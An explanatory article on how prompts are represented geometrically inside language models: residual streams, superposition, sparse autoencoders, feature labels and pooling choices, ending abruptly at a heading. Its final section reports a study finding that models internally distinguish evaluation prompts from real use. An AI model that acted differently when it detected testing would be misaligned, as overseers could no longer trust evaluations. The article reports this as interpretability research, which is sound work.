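# The geometry of prompt representations in language model activation spaces

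## How a prompt becomes a set of vectors inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It first converts the prompt, the text it receives, into long lists of numbers called vectors, which its layers then change step by step. Each vector marks a position in space. Two numbers give a point on a page, three give a point in a room, and a few thousand give a point in a space that nobody can picture, but where distances and angles are still exactly defined. The geometry of prompt representations is the study of where prompts lie in that space, including which ones lie close together, whether they form clusters or curves, and which regions are empty.

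Researchers use this geometry to study how a model organises information, and some put it to practical use. For example, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) flag a prompt as suspect when it lies far from known safe prompts (*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*). Such work needs access to a model's internal numbers, so most of it relies on open models, which anyone can download. The running example below is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025 with 27 billion parameters. It is no longer the newest model in its family, but it works the same way as the others.

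### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, digits and symbols. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives the exact count, 262,144. Gemma's tokenizer keeps spaces and splits numbers into single digits, so "1776" takes four tokens. A common English word normally takes one, so the prompt "The month of the year is January" takes seven. Every text given to Gemma must also start with a special token, which makes eight. The chat version of the model adds more markers around each message, so the same sentence typed into a chat window produces a longer sequence that no longer ends on "January".

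The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. In Gemma 3 27B, this table has one row of 5,376 numbers per vocabulary entry, about 1.4 billion numbers in all. At this stage, the vector for "January" is the same in every prompt. Context changes the vectors only in the model's 62 layers, which come next.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. If x(ℓ, t) stands for the vector at token t after layer ℓ, then

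x(ℓ, t) = x(ℓ−1, t) + attention output + feed-forward output,

with x(0, t) as the row from the table. (Gemma also rescales the vectors on the way into and out of each part.) This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and it equals the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have added so far. An activation vector, written x from here on, is the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

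Attention in these models passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "The" therefore receives nothing about January, while the vector at "January" can draw on the whole sentence. This is why many studies read a prompt from the vector at its last token. In Gemma, five of every six layers also limit attention to the previous 1,024 tokens, which matters only for long prompts. After the last layer, the model compares the last token's vector with one stored vector per vocabulary entry, and the closeness of each match determines the probability of that entry as the next token.

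The eight-token prompt is now an array of 62 layers × 8 tokens × 5,376 dimensions, or 2,666,496 numbers. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026), which uses the same model, also counts the initial token vectors as a layer, which would make this array 63 × 8 × 5,376. It discards the special starting token because transformers tend to produce abnormally large values there.

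Measurements on such an array are affected by how the software stores the vectors and by how their scale changes across layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that, for Llama and Qwen2 models, the Hugging Face library stores the raw residual stream at every layer except the last, which it stores after a final normalisation. The last entry is therefore not directly comparable with the one before it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that in a 46-layer Gemma model, the average length of an activation vector grows from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. A distance of 1,000 between two prompts would exceed the average vector length at the first layer but be only about 2% of it at the last.

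### Concepts as directions

The usual working answer to what the 5,376 numbers mean is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents each feature of its input, such as "this text is in French" or "this is a question", as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the vector as a sum: if features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, and their directions are W₁, W₂, W₃, then

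x = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + f₃W₃ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the text, but only the step from feature strengths to vector is linear. The best-known example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

The evidence for linear structure is more mixed than that example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. It also describes a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear readouts of the model's activations distinguished black pieces from white only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against linearity. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers looked for "my piece" versus "your piece" instead, which showed that the information was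 linear under a different definition of the feature.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, because several models arrange days and months in a circle and numbers along a spiral. "January" in the worked prompt is therefore one of the exceptions. The weak version survives mainly because hardly any result could refute it. They conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. These details are also worth specifying for most other claims about the geometry of prompts.

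A language model needs to represent far more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions. If every feature required a direction at right angles to all the others, Gemma 3 27B could represent only 5,376, one per dimension. According to the superposition hypothesis, models exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which works because few features are active at any moment.

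Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When active features were rare, it stored all five, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows them arranged as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so a feature that is fully on (strength 1) also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two arrows opposite. A threshold removes these errors, but if two non-neighbouring features are fully on together, each reads 0.19 and the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works as long as features are rarely on together in this way.

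High-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, which corresponds to a right angle, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 5,376 the standard deviation is 0.014, so most pairs are within about a degree of 90°. *Representational Capacity* (2026) uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to argue that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the width of the model.

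An activation space can have room for many feature directions without the model being able to read them all. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) analyzes this distinction for m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. An elaborate decoding procedure can recover the features from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). If each feature must be readable by a single linear probe (a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is all the next layer can apply in one step), the requirement rises to roughly k²·log m. In both cases m can be exponentially large, but linear reading tolerates far fewer simultaneous features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found somewhat under 300 active features per token on average in one commercial model. The square of 300 is 90,000, well above the width of Gemma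 3 27B, so ignoring constants, the theorem's guarantee looks out of reach at that level of activity. But the guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features, and typical combinations interfere less.

Garg and colleagues also show that two features can have strongly correlated directions and still be perfectly readable, as long as the probe for each is perpendicular to the direction of the other. Two feature directions being close therefore does not prove that the model confuses the features. Perpendicular directions don't prove much either, since even randomly chosen concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in spaces this large, according to work cited by Lee and colleagues.

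This makes single coordinates hard to interpret. A typical direction in 5,376 dimensions spreads over all the coordinates, so each coordinate receives a small contribution from every active feature and doesn't represent any one of them. The coordinate axes are also largely arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, and the layers' weights to match, would give a model that behaves identically. The axes of trained models are not completely arbitrary, since a few coordinates develop unusual statistics. Still, researchers have to find the meaningful directions some other way, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of a large dictionary.

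### Clouds of prompts, of tokens and of features

To compare prompts, a researcher fixes one layer and one readout position, which is the token (or the rule for combining tokens) from which to take the vector. Each prompt yields one prompt vector, and these vectors form a point cloud. Replacing "January" in the example with each of the other months gives a cloud of twelve points in 5,376 dimensions at every layer. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds this cloud in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, from the last token of each prompt. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses a larger set, taking 4,096-dimensional vectors from the last token of 1,000 text samples at 64 points inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the linear picture holds, prompts that share active features share terms in their sums and so tend to lie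 near one another.

The literature also uses "point cloud" for two other objects. One is the set of all tokens within a single prompt. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of such token clouds, which is the number of independent directions in which a cloud varies locally, in texts of 1,024 tokens. Shuffling the tokens of a text into nonsense raised the intrinsic dimension. They report that Cheng and colleagues, who took only the last token from each of many texts, found that shuffling lowered it. The two results are compatible because the token cloud reflects how the parts of one text differ from each other, while the prompt cloud reflects how whole texts differ at their ends. Shuffling may well increase the variety within a text while removing much of what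 distinguished it from other texts.

The other object is a set of points that represent SAE features rather than texts. Each point is a feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) examined about 16,000 of these directions from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Features that tend to fire in the same documents also lay near each other, far more than random directions would, and code and mathematics features had a distinct region. This result does not show whether prompts about code also form a cluster. The set has one point per feature, however often the feature fires, whereas a prompt vector is a weighted mixture of many features that varies with the prompt.

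### Distances in thousands of dimensions

Distances between points also behave differently than they do on a page. The standard reference case is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with no structure in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance 1. The difference between two such points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance averages 2d over d coordinates. Its standard deviation is only √(8d), because chance excesses in some coordinates cancel shortfalls in others. The distance itself is therefore about √(2d), with a relative spread of about 1/√(2d), which shrinks as d grows.

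In two dimensions (d = 2), the spread of distances between points is about half the average distance, so some pairs are much closer than others. At d = 5,376, the typical distance is 103.7 and the spread is 1, or about 1%. Among 1,000 other points, the nearest neighbour of a given point is only about 5% closer than the farthest. This happens because every point lies at nearly the same distance from the centre, about √d, and the directions from the centre to any two points are nearly at right angles. Every pair therefore forms almost the same triangle with the centre.

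Real activations show part of this pattern. In the single-author preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) reports that vector lengths concentrate in a thin shell in all eighteen models tested, and argues that prompts must therefore differ mainly in direction. But the effect on distances is weaker because activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the variances along the independent directions of a Gaussian cloud are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the relative spread of distances is 1/√(2D), where D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) is the effective number of dimensions. D equals d when all the variances are the same and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. For prompts that call for a one-word answer, Guda finds fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next token.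 D = 20 would mean a spread of 16%, but Guda's result covers only one part of the vector and one kind of prompt, so it gives no estimate for the whole vector.

D affects how to interpret any reported distance. Suppose two prompts are 4% closer together than the average pair. In an isotropic cloud of 5,376 dimensions, that gap is about four standard deviations, and chance would almost never produce it for a pair picked in advance. With D = 20, the same gap is only a quarter of a standard deviation, which chance would often produce.

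## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes each activation vector into a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers can then check which directions two prompts share, whereas the distance between the two vectors doesn't show what the prompts have in common. The SAE is a separate two-layer network. Researchers train it on activation vectors from one place in an already trained language model, often the residual stream after a given layer, without changing the language model.

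### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a code z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per SAE feature. Multiplying x by a row gives a score that is high when x points along that row, b_enc shifts the score, and the activation function σ sets low scores to zero. The code therefore has one entry per feature, never negative and usually zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

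x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The columns d₁, d₂ and so on of W_dec are the decoder directions, and b_dec is a constant offset. The linear representation hypothesis proposes the same kind of sum for x. However, the autoencoder's directions are learned in training and are not guaranteed to match the directions the language model uses.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over billions of tokens:

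loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. An SAE has more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so many different codes can reconstruct the same vector, and the penalty favors the sparser ones.

A two-dimensional example shows how the sparsity penalty favors one code over another that reconstructs the vector equally well. The three decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and both offsets are zero. The vector x = (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ and 2d₃, so the codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both reconstruct it exactly. The usual penalties are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations, and L0, the number of active features. Both favor the second code, which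 has an L1 norm of 2 rather than 2.8 and one active feature rather than two.

Codes between these two also reconstruct the vector. If feature 3 has activation t, the other two need 1.2 − 0.6t and 1.6 − 0.8t, which gives an L1 norm of 2.8 − 0.4t. The L1 norm therefore falls steadily as t rises from 0 to 2, while L0 stays at 3 while t is between 0 and 2 and drops to 1 only when t reaches 2. Training a neural network relies on following slopes, so L1 is a much easier penalty to train with.

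The code depends on the dictionary. Without d₃, it would be (1.2, 1.6, 0). With d₃, the SAE returns only the third feature, even if the language model produced x by combining two independent features along d₁ and d₂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, consider it plausible that the sparsity penalty has this effect in practice, leading large SAEs to use part of their dictionary for frequent combinations of features they already have.

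### Four ways to make the code sparse

The encoder has to find a sparse code in a single step, without trying out alternatives. Suppose that the rows of W_enc equal the decoder directions, which is a common starting point for training. The scores for x = (1.2, 1.6) are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All three are positive, although only the third feature should be active, and the outcome depends on σ:

| Encoder | Code | Reconstruction |
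|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offset 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 2.0) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| ReLU, offset −1.6 | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) |
| TopK, K = 1 | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the original design. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so only a negative offset can bring the first two features to zero here, and the same offset cuts the third from 2 to 0.4. A trained encoder can partly compensate with different weights, but the L1 penalty also shrinks activations. If only d₃ is active, an activation of z gives a loss of (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best value is 1.8, although the true strength is 2.

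An autoencoder can also lower its L1 penalty without making its activations sparser. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Lieberum and colleagues instead fix the length of every direction at 1.

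**TopK** keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Because this fixes the sparsity in advance, the loss needs only the reconstruction error, as in the SAEs of *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025). The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated question.

**BatchTopK** relaxes TopK's limit of K active features per vector by keeping the n × K highest scores across a batch of n activation vectors (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). If K = 2 and two tokens have scores of (5, 4, 3) and (1, 0.5, 0.2), TopK keeps two scores from each, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1. The first token then has three active features and the second has one. The code for one vector therefore depends on which other vectors are in the batch, which would make comparisons between prompts unreliable. To avoid this,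 the method switches after training to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in training batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure. In the original tests on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK outperformed TopK at every K.

**JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged and scores below it become zero. The penalty is usually L0. In the example with d₃ alone, keeping the feature at full strength adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds 2² = 4, so the best activation is exactly 2 whenever λ is below 4. Keeping a feature of strength s that overlaps with no other lowers the loss if s² exceeds λ. L0 has no useful slope, so training uses an approximate one. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had shown a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and error than the alternatives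 in earlier tests, and because the number of active features can vary by token.

The choice of variant seems to have little effect on how interpretable the features are. Lieberum and colleagues report that human raters found features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally interpretable. The choice matters more for geometry, because it determines whether all codes have the same number of active features and whether the feature magnitudes are systematically too small.

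### How large real SAEs are

For some of the models that Chen and colleagues use in their safety detector, the activation vector has about 4,096 dimensions and the SAE has 16,384 features, about four times as many. About 100 of those features (0.6%) are active per input. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares documents using an SAE with 65,536 features, which the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

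Templeton and colleagues trained much larger SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 2%, 35% and 65% of these features, respectively, were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had nearly 12 million live features, so the nominal size of a dictionary can greatly exceed the number of directions that any prompt could activate.

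Training SAEs at this scale takes a lot of computing power and storage, so most researchers download ones that others have trained. One such collection, Gemma Scope, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, each with between 16,000 and a million features. Lieberum and colleagues report that training took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and that the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes).

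*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to five sizes of Gemma 3, including the 27B model of the running example. Every layer of that model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, trained with a target of 10 or 100 active features. At layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 (counting from 0), the options go up to a million features and a target of 150. An SAE with a target of 100 turns the 5,376 numbers for "January" into a list of roughly 100 features and their strengths. An SAE with 256,000 features is itself large, with about 1.4 billion numbers in each of its two matrices, as many as in Gemma's whole token table.

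Since activation vectors differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, both Gemma Scope releases rescale them during training so that their mean squared length is 1. Without rescaling, a λ that imposes a heavy penalty at one layer would have a negligible effect at another.

The reconstruction is never perfect. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much worse the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Predictions worsened more with SAEs on the residual stream than with SAEs on the outputs of single attention or feed-forward sublayers, probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

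The errors also vary with token position and type of text. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error was close to zero at the start of a text, rose quickly over the first few tokens and then levelled off. The damage to predictions was smallest on mathematics exercises and largest on multilingual records of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the result on the parliamentary records was weak because the training text was mostly English. Short English prompts and long multilingual ones may therefore lose different amounts of information when their activations are encoded.

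SAEs trained on ordinary text can also be mismatched to chat. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model worked almost as well on its chat version when judged by how much they damaged the model's predictions, but less well when judged by reconstruction error. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained further on chat conversations, which are the more natural choice for prompts in chat format.

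### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature an index but no name. To find out what a feature represents, researchers commonly collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what they share, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes. Jiang and colleagues give the model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, for contrast. In their SAE, feature 30,037 has the label "model is stuck in repetitive output loop".

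Other language models then check the labels. In the test that McDougall and colleagues use, a model receives a label and a shuffled list of texts and must identify which texts activate the feature. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active on texts like those in the test, but the label can still mislead in several ways.

A feature's label fits its strong activations better than its weak ones. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature whose strongest activations nearly all came from mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also came from other bridges and monuments. The strength may represent the model's confidence, the feature may cover a broader idea with the bridge at its centre, or the SAE may have separated the features badly. Labels become less reliable when a researcher records only whether each feature is on or off, because a weak activation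 then counts as much as a strong one.

A feature's label is also better evidence about a prompt when the feature is active than when it is inactive. Templeton and colleagues could check whether the Golden Gate Bridge was present when its feature fired, but they found it harder to measure how reliably the feature fires when the bridge is present. A specific feature sometimes fires instead of a general one that should also fire, which researchers call feature absorption. A prompt may therefore be about dogs even if the "dogs" feature is inactive.

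A feature's label also depends on the texts used to produce it. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled their features using web documents and chat logs, label-based searches improved for collections that resembled those sources. In another test, they asked a model to answer the same questions in different tones. The feature that best picked out the "organized" tone had a label about question-and-answer transitions in educational content, which would have misled a reader about the difference it had detected. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features and suggest that Goodfire may have removed many of the harmful ones. If so, the missing labels would be concentrated among the features most relevant to a study of dangerous prompts.

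A high automated interpretability score doesn't prove that the language model learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained and random transformers. A transformer with random weights still assigns each token its own vector, so an SAE could find a feature for a particular word, and a label naming that word would predict the feature's activations well. High scores are more informative for features that respond to something no single word reveals.

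### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

With 100 active features out of 16,384, the average feature is active on 0.6% of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues, like other groups before them, found a small cluster of features that are active far more often, which researchers call dense features. They are hard to label because the texts that activate them have little in common when a feature is active on half of all tokens. For a while, nobody knew whether dense features represented anything in the language model or were an accident of training.

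Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are an accident of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by these features from every activation vector and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the dense features came back. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not make dense features go away. If dense features were an accident of training, they should have reappeared in any new SAE, so the experiment is good evidence that they come from the activations.

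Dense features also tend to come in opposed pairs. Sun and colleagues compared each feature with every other feature by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by that of their decoder directions, and took the highest product as the feature's score. Opposed features have both similarities close to −1, so their product is close to 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pairs arise because feature activations cannot be negative, so a quantity that is +3 in one prompt and −3 in another needs one feature for positive values and another for negative values. Together the two features represent a single line through activation space, and one or the other may well be active on most tokens.

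Many of these lines carry a recognisable signal. Some track a token's position in its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. In early layers, others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Near the end of the model, alphabet features raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a given letter. These made up 20% of the dense features at layer 25. For 40% of the dense features at that layer, more than a fifth of the encoder row's length lay in a part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on the choice of the next token. Deleting one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more confident.

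The oddest group of features seems to have no fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested eleven such pairs by pushing the activations towards one feature in the pair while the model continued a text. A second language model judged which feature's topic the continuation matched. It was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it compared the continuation with passages from the same text, and in 53–80% when the passages came from other texts. This suggests that these features mark whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognised. Either way, two prompts can share such a feature without sharing a topic.

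The study explains fewer than half of the dense features, and nearly all of its interpretation is based on one small model. Some dense features may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Even where the subspace is real, the SAE's directions within it may not align with the quantities the model uses.

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead penalized frequent activation and eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens, partly because rarer features tend to be easier to interpret. If Sun and colleagues are right that the signals are in the activations, the penalty can't have removed them from the model, so they must now be spread over rarer features or left in the reconstruction error. Codes from the two releases may therefore represent properties such as text position quite differently. With dense position features, the codes for two prompts on the same topic could be far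 apart partly because one prompt is longer.

### What the objective rewards

An SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation vector accurately with few active features, and neither term of its loss compares two vectors. Jiang and colleagues point out that SAEs, unlike the dense embeddings common in search engines, are not optimised for similarity.

Some similarity is still preserved. Because the decoder is linear, two nearly identical codes always give nearly identical reconstructions, but two nearly identical vectors can have very different codes. In the two-dimensional example with TopK and K = 1, the vector (2, 0.9) has scores of 2, 0.9 and 1.92, so TopK keeps only feature 1 and the code is (2, 0, 0). The vector (2, 1.1) has scores of 2, 1.1 and 2.08, so TopK keeps only feature 3 and the code is (0, 0, 2.08). The vectors are 0.2 apart, but their codes are 2.9 apart and have no active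 feature in common. TopK and JumpReLU both allow such jumps, whereas the output of a ReLU encoder changes continuously, though it can still change steeply.

Squared error also treats larger components of the activation as more important. Under an L0 penalty, the code includes a feature only if it reduces the error by more than λ, so it can omit a small component even if the model's answer depends on it. McDougall and colleagues address this for a few SAEs with a short final round of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. This favours features that affect those predictions, but the training still doesn't compare prompts.

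Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, tested how much sparse encoding changes the arrangement of activation vectors. They ran prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements through three small models and looked for clusters before and after encoding. In seven of the nine combinations of model and topic, the number of clusters fell or stayed the same, and in eight the cluster centres moved closer together overall. The layout of the centres also changed, by between 0.15 and 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that shifting, rotating and rescaling would make the two layouts coincide. The SAE may account for only part of these changes, because the group compressed both sets of vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP before looking for clusters, and UMAP itself distorts distances.

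## How the distance between two prompts is defined

A prompt of eight tokens has eight activation vectors at every layer, but most distance formulas compare only two vectors. To measure the distance between two prompts, a researcher has to pick a layer, reduce each prompt's token vectors to a single vector, and choose a formula. Each of these choices can change which prompts are neighbours.

### From many token vectors to one

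*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common ways to get one vector from a prompt of n tokens. The last-token readout uses only x(n), the vector at the final token. Mean pooling takes the average, (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n)) / n. Max pooling takes the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens, so different coordinates of the result can come from different tokens.

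The last token can draw on the whole prompt, but its vector contains only what attention has carried to that position, and the model uses it to predict the next token rather than to summarise the text. The vector also depends on which token comes last. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured this with 2,000 passages per model, 40 for each of 50 common final tokens. It tested whether a passage's vector is already closer to the endpoint of its own path through the layers than to the endpoints of other passages. In all six models, the vectors were closer to their own endpoints on average from the first measured layer, but the margin was smaller when the other passages ended in the same token. Two prompts can therefore look similar in early layers partly because both end in a question mark. The wider context also contributes, since a margin remained even with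 the direction of the final token's initial vector removed.

Researchers designing a prompt set can avoid this problem by ending every prompt with the same token. Chat templates usually do this already, since they end with the same marker whatever the user wrote.

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, which dilutes features that are active on only a few tokens. If an SAE feature has an activation of 5 on one token out of 100 and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.05. A feature with an activation of 0.2 on every token has a mean four times as large. Very different sets of token vectors can also have the same mean. In models that read from left to right, the vectors of early tokens reflect little of the prompt. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, therefore also tried a weighted average for GPT-2, with weights that rise steadily from the first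 token to the last.

Jiang and colleagues use max pooling to represent a whole document by one code, in which each entry is a feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. The drawback is that a single accidental activation counts as much as a theme that runs through the document. Max pooling suits sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes better than raw activations because SAE activations are never negative and each belongs to one feature. The coordinate axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, and rotating them would change which values are the highest.

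The order of pooling and encoding affects the resulting code. The SAE in the two-dimensional example had decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With TopK and K = 1, two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which average to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Averaging the activation vectors first gives (0.5, 0.5), with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the code is (0, 0, 0.7). Its only active feature is one that neither token activates. SAEs are trained on the vectors of single tokens, so encoding each token before pooling is closer to their training.

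Max pooling also makes the number of active features grow with the length of the prompt. Suppose that an SAE has 16,384 features, that 100 are active at each token, and that every token activates a random selection. The expected number of features active somewhere in a prompt of n tokens is then

16,384 × (1 − (1 − 100/16,384)ⁿ).

This gives about 780 features for 8 tokens, 7,500 for 100 tokens and nearly the whole dictionary for 1,000 tokens. Even if the 100-token prompt activated every feature of the 8-token prompt, only about a tenth of the features active in either prompt would be active in both. A clustering method could separate such prompts by length alone.

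Real prompts gather features more slowly because tokens in the same text share many features, but the growth is still large enough to be a practical problem. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) warn in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that combining the active features of all tokens typically produces very large sets, up to the entire dictionary. Comparing prompts of equal length can limit the effect. The last-token readout avoids it by using only one token's code, regardless of prompt length.

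None of the three readouts is best for every purpose. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) placed single words and short phrases in the sentence "This is a …" and got the most consistent results across models by averaging over the tokens of the word or phrase itself. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found that averages generally worked better than the special token that BERT, another older model, places at the start of a text. All these comparisons measure how well a readout recovers categories that people have chosen, so the best readout for one set of categories may not be the best for another.

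### Evaluation awareness in Nemotron3-49B

The readout can determine whether a distinction between prompts appears at all. A preprint by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examines whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but framed it either as talking to a real user or as talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer of six open models, they subtracted the last-token vector of the evaluator version from that of the user version and averaged the 16 differences to get one direction. They then projected 100 real conversations from the WildChat dataset and 100 items from MASK, an honesty benchmark, onto this direction to see whether the two kinds of prompt separated. They repeated the test with ten different samples.

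They measure separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen user prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benchmark prompt. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 is perfect separation in the opposite direction. With the last-token readout, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. But in Nemotron3-49B, a 49-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in all the rest. A study that read only the last token in this model's middle layers would have missed the distinction.

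For Nemotron, Heidari and colleagues also averaged the scores over all the tokens of each prompt, which is the same as projecting the mean-pooled vector. With this averaging, the early layers separated benchmark prompts from real conversations only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.55–0.6. In the middle and late layers, the AUROC was about 0.3, meaning that benchmark prompts tended to score as more user-like than the real conversations.

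The direction of the difference also depended on the benchmark. When the group set a cut-off using mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness, the cut-off classified MASK prompts and conversations less accurately than chance, so the mean-pooled score doesn't simply measure whether a prompt looks like a test. Benchmark items and conversations differ in subject, style and length, and any of these could contribute to the separation. Heidari and colleagues don't know why the last-token signal fades so early. They suggest Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal over more tokens than in the other models.

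### Which layer to read

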